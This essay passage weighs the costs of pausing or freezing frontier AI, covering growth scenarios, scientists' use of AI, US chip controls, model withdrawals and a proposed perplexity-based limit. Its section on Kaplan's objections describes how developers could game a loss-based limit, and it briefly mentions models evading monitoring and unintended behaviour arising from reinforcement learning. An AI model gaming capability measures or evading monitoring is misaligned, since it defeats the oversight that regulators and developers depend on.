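"Stopping AI" can mean three things, and society would lose very different amounts under each. A government could switch off the AI that society already uses. It could let people keep using today's models but stop developers from training better ones. The phrase could also refer to forgoing future AI, which is the difference between what society would have under that freeze and what developers would otherwise have built.

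An example with invented growth rates shows how much the effects of switching off AI, freezing it, and letting it improve could differ. Suppose output is 100 today and would grow 2% a year without any help from AI. Switching off today's AI would cut output by 2% at once. If governments froze AI instead, companies would spend ten years finding new uses for existing models, which would raise growth to 2.5% during that time. If AI kept improving, growth would be 3% for the first ten years. After that it might stay at 3% or jump to 10%.

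| What happens to AI | Output after 10 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Governments switch it off | 119 | 178 |
| Governments freeze it | 128 | 190 |
| It improves, and growth stays at 3% | 134 | 243 |
| It improves, and growth jumps to 10% after ten years | 134 | 904 |
| Governments freeze it for ten years, then it follows the path above | 128 | 446 |

After ten years of the freeze, output is about 5% lower than it would have been. After thirty years, it is either a fifth or four fifths lower, depending on whether growth would have jumped without the freeze. The estimated loss therefore depends almost entirely on a prediction about the distant future, which today's statistics can't settle.

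Even the most expensive freeze in the table does not halt progress. Growth falls back to 2%, the rate Americans have been used to since 1870. People would miss out on an acceleration they might otherwise have had, which could be an enormous loss, but their society would still improve. The ten-year freeze halves output in the thirtieth year, but the economy reaches 904 only about seven years later than it would have without one.

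A freeze imposed after growth had already jumped would feel much more like a halt to voters, because growth might fall from 10% to 2% within a few years. It could fall further, since scientists might have forgotten how to work without AI, or never learned. This is the best form of the electricity argument, and it's a reason for governments to pause early if they pause at all.

Yet the growth model casts some doubt on this picture. In the model, growth is fast because investors can add workers by buying chips. If existing AI could already do most jobs, a ban on training better models would not stop anyone from running more copies of it. The economy would lose any gains from better models, but its workforce could still grow with investment. Growth would collapse only if governments also limited the supply of chips or the use of existing models.

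### What scientists already use AI for

Reliance on frontier AI matters most in science, because a pause that slowed discovery would affect every field that uses the discoveries. Scientists have adopted AI quickly. In a survey that Aiken (2026) cites, 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a list of over 2,600 specialised models. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may have reached too many enthusiasts. Several of the study's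 researchers work for Google, which sells AI.

AI saves scientists less time than it appears to, because they have to check what it produces. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking. Faster analysis has also left many of them waiting for experiments. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as laboratory work, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested ideas. If AI disappeared tomorrow, these scientists would have fewer new ideas to test, but the backlog could keep their laboratories busy for some time.

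Scientists' use of AI is also very uneven. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but accounted for only about 12% of sessions, since much of it is physical work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of what the average scientist asked ChatGPT to help with. Scientists could carry on without most of these uses, though they would work more slowly.

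Mathematics is now the clearest exception. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. Without AI, mathematicians would still have these proofs but could hardly continue solving problems at this pace.

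It's harder to say how much the rest of society would notice a pause. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, but had no doubt that some of the ideas would eventually prove useful once people understood them. Mathematics has often taken decades to reach engineers, so a pause might do damage that nobody could see for a long time.

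Some other sciences rely on specialised models, which most proposals for a pause would spare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mentions one such model, Aardvark Weather, which replaced the whole sequence of calculations behind a conventional weather forecast. A forecaster who uses such a system has little need of a frontier chatbot. The report also finds that the clearest breakthroughs come in fields with plenty of well-organised data, such as structural biology.

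### What a freeze would leave and what it would take away

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, so scientists would lose only future improvements. Anthropic has modelled the gains from both existing and future AI. If every researcher made full use of today's AI, research output would rise to 1.96 times its former level in computing, 2.02 times in statistics and 1.41 times in chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). If future AI could do all non-physical work, output would rise 15 to 16 times in the computational fields and three to four times in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work.

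Anthropic presents these as scenarios, not forecasts, and its model does not fully account for the cost of equipment or the quality of ideas. If the figures are roughly right, a freeze would prevent far more of AI's gains in computing and statistics than it would preserve. The difference would be smaller in chemistry but still large, since future AI would more than double what scientists could do with today's AI. Either way, research would go faster under a freeze than it did before AI.

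MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicting that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That would be a tenfold speedup. Anthropic's own economists estimate about a third of that for laboratory sciences, even if AI does all the thinking. Amodei could still be right if robots also take over the experiments, or if better ideas make many experiments unnecessary.

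Evidence from mathematics suggests that scientists are far from exhausting what existing models can do. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released solutions or partial solutions to 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. At that price, mathematicians could try the same model on thousands of other problems, or give it several more attempts at the ones it did not solve. A freeze would probably affect mathematics later than one might expect, although the hardest problems might have to wait for better models.

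### Aiming the pause at AI that improves AI

Some people who fear AI argue that a well-designed pause could even speed up the rest of science for a while. They think the serious danger comes from using AI to improve AI, which includes AI research, chip design and the programming that supports them. They consider proving theorems or predicting protein structures safe by comparison. AI companies now spend a great deal on teaching models to do AI research, and a pause that prohibited only this would free their chips, money and staff for biology and materials science. The companies would also have a reason to comply, because they could stay in business.

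This reply depends on how AI systems acquire their abilities. If a model becomes good mainly at what its developers train it to do, they could spend a frontier model's whole budget on biology and get a model that excelled at biology but had little knowledge of how to build AI. Supporters guess that such a model might be 10 to 100 times as capable in biology as a general model of the same size. However, much of the recent evidence points the other way. The internal models that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis were versions of Claude, which is also a leading model for programming.

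Another reason for caution is Codreanu and colleagues' finding that scientists use general and specialised models for different jobs, and that each kind makes the other more useful. A chemist may use a specialised model to predict how a molecule will behave and a general one to write the code that analyses the prediction. Holding back the general model would make the specialised one somewhat less valuable but still useful, and the chemist could keep using the general models that already existed.

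A pause of this kind would be hard to police because inspectors would have to examine the data and exercises used in a training run, not just measure its size. Companies would argue, sometimes correctly, that practice at AI research also made a model better at biology. Supporters admit that such a pause would be harder to enforce than a broader one, but accept this to reduce the loss to science. Kurzweil's narrower bans involved the same tradeoff.

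They also accept that the benefit would be temporary, because other fields would eventually progress more slowly without better general models. But they doubt that an unrestricted race would be as good for science as people assume. Companies racing to improve AI might outbid everyone else for chips, leaving scientists unable to afford to run the better models.

### Robots and the supply of chips

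One optimistic forecast is that growth would exceed 5% a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because companies would keep adapting it, especially to control robots. On this view, robots would take over at least a tenth of manual work by 2030 with or without a pause. Sceptics consider that very unlikely in either case. Laboratory bottlenecks support the sceptics, at least on timing, because researchers can so far automate only a limited range of experiments. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these were mostly in chemistry and that experiments on animals were much harder to automate.

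The effect on other technologies would also depend on whether the pause limited chips or training runs. Limiting the supply of AI chips would raise their price for every buyer, including robotics companies. A shortage would slow robotics companies less than developers of language models, because robotics is held back more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. But one of the main ways to get that data is to have robots practise in simulation, which takes a lot of computing. A limit on the size of training runs would spare most of this work, particularly if it exempted specialised systems, as MIRI's draft could.

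Heninger's examples of industries that stopped without holding back other industries are most reassuring about a freeze in the next few years. The American economy absorbed the loss of new nuclear plants because coal and gas could produce the same electricity. People are a partial substitute for AI because they can still do most of what it does, though more slowly. They would be a poor substitute in an economy where AI did most of the work, and governments would then have to keep existing models running to absorb the loss.

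### The risks of going without

Some opponents of a pause also deny that AI is dangerous in a way that would justify an exception, and growth forecasts will not settle that disagreement. They argue that major technologies have always ended some people's way of life. Farming did this to most hunter-gatherers, often violently, and few people now wish that nobody had invented it. They add that if digital minds one day replaced humanity, the lives of those minds would matter too. Critics reply that most hunter-gatherers never chose farming, since farmers outnumbered them and pushed them aside, and that the disappearance of a culture is not the same as everyone's death.

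Society may need AI to survive other dangers. Astral Codex Ten expected a future without AI to be "short and grim", most likely because somebody would use synthetic biology to kill everyone. If that didn't happen, it expected stagnation, falling birth rates and worsening governments to gradually ruin the world. It put the chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century at more than 50% without AI, and the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%.

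One writer's guesses show why the length of a pause matters so much. The writer puts the risk from AI at 20% and the risk of collapse from other dangers at 50% over a century. Spread evenly, that 50% comes to about 7% in ten years (1 − 0.5^(0.1) ≈ 0.067). This comparison assumes that collapse is as bad as extinction and that AI would remove the other dangers once it arrived safely. A ten-year pause would then improve humanity's chances if it reduced the risk from AI to below about 14%. A hundred-year pause would worsen them even if it made AI perfectly safe.

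The ten-year calculation probably overstates the case against a pause, since Astral Codex Ten expected the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical. The blog therefore remained open to short, carefully designed pauses. Its forecast also assumes that only AI, or perhaps genetic enhancement, could rescue a declining society. If existing models and specialised tools could help develop vaccines and detect new diseases, people would still have some of the protection they needed during a freeze on frontier AI.

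## Whether restrictions on AI have stayed narrow in practice

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips since 2022. In 2026 it also began restricting finished models and, reportedly, one line of research. These measures give some evidence of how far a limit on one part of AI spreads to other parts, though none of them aimed to stop frontier AI everywhere.

### Chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them from its armed forces. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed two chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as the chips they replaced but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. A year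 later the department dropped the data limit and relied on calculating power, which ended sales of both chips.

The new rule, which came a year after the chip controls began, also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold mainly for video games. Nvidia made a slower version for China. Matthew Barnett had named video game chips as something an AI ban might eventually have to cover.

| Date | Change | Effect on scope |
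|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips, and for equipment used in advanced Chinese chip factories | New |
| October 2023 | Chips with slower data links, one gaming card, and sales to more than 40 other countries | Wider |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | Wider |
| January 2025 | Chip sales to most of the world, and the weights of some unpublished models | Wider, but withdrawn before companies had to comply |
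| April 2025 | The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits | Wider |
| August 2025 | H20 sales resume, with the government taking 15% of the revenue | Narrower |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25% share | Narrower |

The US government widened its export controls on AI chips when buyers found ways around them, and the Trump administration narrowed them when it decided that American companies were losing too much business. It allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which by the Commerce Department's measure has more than three times the computing power that the 2023 rule allowed. The administration raised the limit as chips improved, whereas plans for an AI ban often assume that governments will lower limits as technology improves.

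The controls affected ordinary computing from the beginning. The 2022 rule restricted equipment for making advanced flash memory, which phones and laptops use for storage. China retaliated in December 2024 by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers need for fibre-optic cables and LEDs as well as chips. It suspended the ban eleven months later. The controls were broad partly because American officials wanted to hold back Chinese chipmaking as well as Chinese AI. A rule aimed only at frontier AI might not have to be as broad.

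### Smuggled chips and borrowed answers

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, so 140,000 would be enough for almost 70 clusters of that size. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling, but PBS News reports that he told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed it was happening.

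Smugglers can buy the chips legally in one country and send them to another. The chip tracking in MIRI's draft treaty would make that harder, so the smuggling is stronger evidence against a sales rule without tracking than against tracking.

After four years of chip controls, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available American models by about three months, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips, but DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip ban was a bigger problem for the company than money. Epoch AI attributes only about 5% of the world's frontier AI chips to China, although its count may miss smuggled ones. The controls seem to have limited China's chip supply more than the quality of its models.

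Part of the explanation may be distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters quoted an American official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason China had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one reason among several.

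Chip controls can't prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, because collecting those answers takes only an account and an internet connection. Stopping it would mean checking who uses American models and what they ask. Restrictions that began with hardware would then also apply to customers who never buy chips.

### Models withdrawn or held back

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed the national security agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It also directed them to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to be covered.

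Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the order as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic couldn't quickly distinguish them from foreign users. The company restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days.

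On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration, and warns of an advantage for Chinese competitors.

Both restrictions were narrow in that they applied to particular models and did not restrict anyone's chips. But they made other companies less certain about what they could release. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the approach a "shadow AI policy" because officials intervened case by case without clear rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary programme as a licensing system that companies cannot refuse, and an October analysis in Lawfare reached much the same conclusion. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has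 Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that the public knew little about this scrutiny.

People disagree about the purpose of the June order, so it is hard to judge whether it worked. The administration cited security, but the commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, which had been arguing with them for almost a year about military uses of Claude. The pressure on OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against that explanation, since a grudge against Anthropic would not account for it. Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this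 way.

These restrictions applied to releasing models and did not stop anyone from training them. The companies kept testing more capable models in private, and that testing led to the next dispute.

### The cryptography request

Anthropic had been publishing its discoveries about encryption. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use.

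Later discoveries were more sensitive. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, about unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the encryption in general use, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) gives a second-hand account of the request, which would have limited any further research to a small team coordinating closely with the NSA.

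It is unclear whether a pause took place. VandeHei could not establish that every company had agreed. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the government's new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

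The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had objected to any slowing of research the day before, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supported coordination with the government and careful disclosure of dangerous findings. But she argued that people trust encryption because experts have spent decades trying to break it, and that nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

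The joint statement gives her argument some support, because two competing companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. Others with similar models could presumably do the same. But a pause might be useful if it lasted until people had replaced the vulnerable systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI needed until 2027 to replace their own, and slower organisations will need longer. If a Chinese laboratory is only months behind, a pause by American companies might not last long enough to protect the slower organisations.

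The request was very narrow, covering one subject at a few companies. Their announced safeguards would affect more people. The companies intend to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but an engineer checking a bank's security may ask the same questions as a thief. The companies did not explain how their models would distinguish between them.

### A limit based on perplexity

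In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman pointed to perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier, as a possible measure of progress.

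Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a passage that it did not see in training, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. They take the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to each correct token, average these, and reverse the sign. The result is the loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

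The table combines OpenAI's loss figures from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) with Pachocki's forecast, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The third column is a geometric average.

| Loss | Perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
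| 0.90 | 2.47 | 40% | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Models begin to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Small changes in the score can therefore accompany large changes in ability. At the pace METR's researchers calculated for the period since February 2026, OpenAI's score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier pace. A limit at 0.70 could affect the leading companies soon.

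Pachocki acknowledged several difficulties, including that companies' scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic divides each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. For example, a model that treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39. A model that splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2 predicts the word equally well, but its average loss per token is 0.69. Researchers could correct for this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, if every company kept that text out of its training data.

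### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss, first because it misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

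Kaplan also thought companies could evade the limit at almost no cost by training a model to have a worse loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, getting every word with a Z wrong, but it could still do research. They still favoured a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of rules, because a number is harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

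His third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered potentially more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that badly designed tasks contributed to some recent incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers had not intended. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the scale of pretraining would weaken as companies found other ways to improve their models.

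These are persuasive objections to using perplexity alone. Nvidia had done something similar with its chips for China, which met the limit on data speed but kept most of what customers wanted. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A limit based on all of these would cover more of what AI companies do, but it would still apply to only a few companies.

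Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the OpenAI proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if an independent verifier decides when the safeguards are good enough, but Altman and Brockman didn't name one. According to The Rupture Brief, they wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that a company will sometimes stop voluntarily, but it doesn't show that several competitors would stop together, or for long.

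### Four years of evidence at most

Most of these limits have little or no legal force, and only the chip controls have lasted longer than a year.

| Measure | Legal force | Record by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Binding | Just over four years |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Binding | 19 days |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | A government request | Announced in June 2026 |
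| Government testing before release | Voluntary on paper | Six months since the executive order |
| Pause on cryptography research | A reported request, which the NSA disputes | Weeks, if it happened |
| Limits on perplexity | None | Proposed in November 2026 |

The chip controls are the strongest evidence for Barnett's prediction that a limit on AI would have to widen. Officials extended them to new products and countries after companies found ways around the first version. But officials have so far enforced them through licences and prosecutions, not searches of people's homes, and have reversed some of the extensions. The newer measures look narrower, perhaps only because people have had less time to evade them.

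All of these restrictions were also easier for the United States to accept than a ban would be. The chip controls mainly affected a rival country, and the June restrictions delayed American products by only weeks. American companies could keep training more capable models throughout, and any pauses were voluntary.
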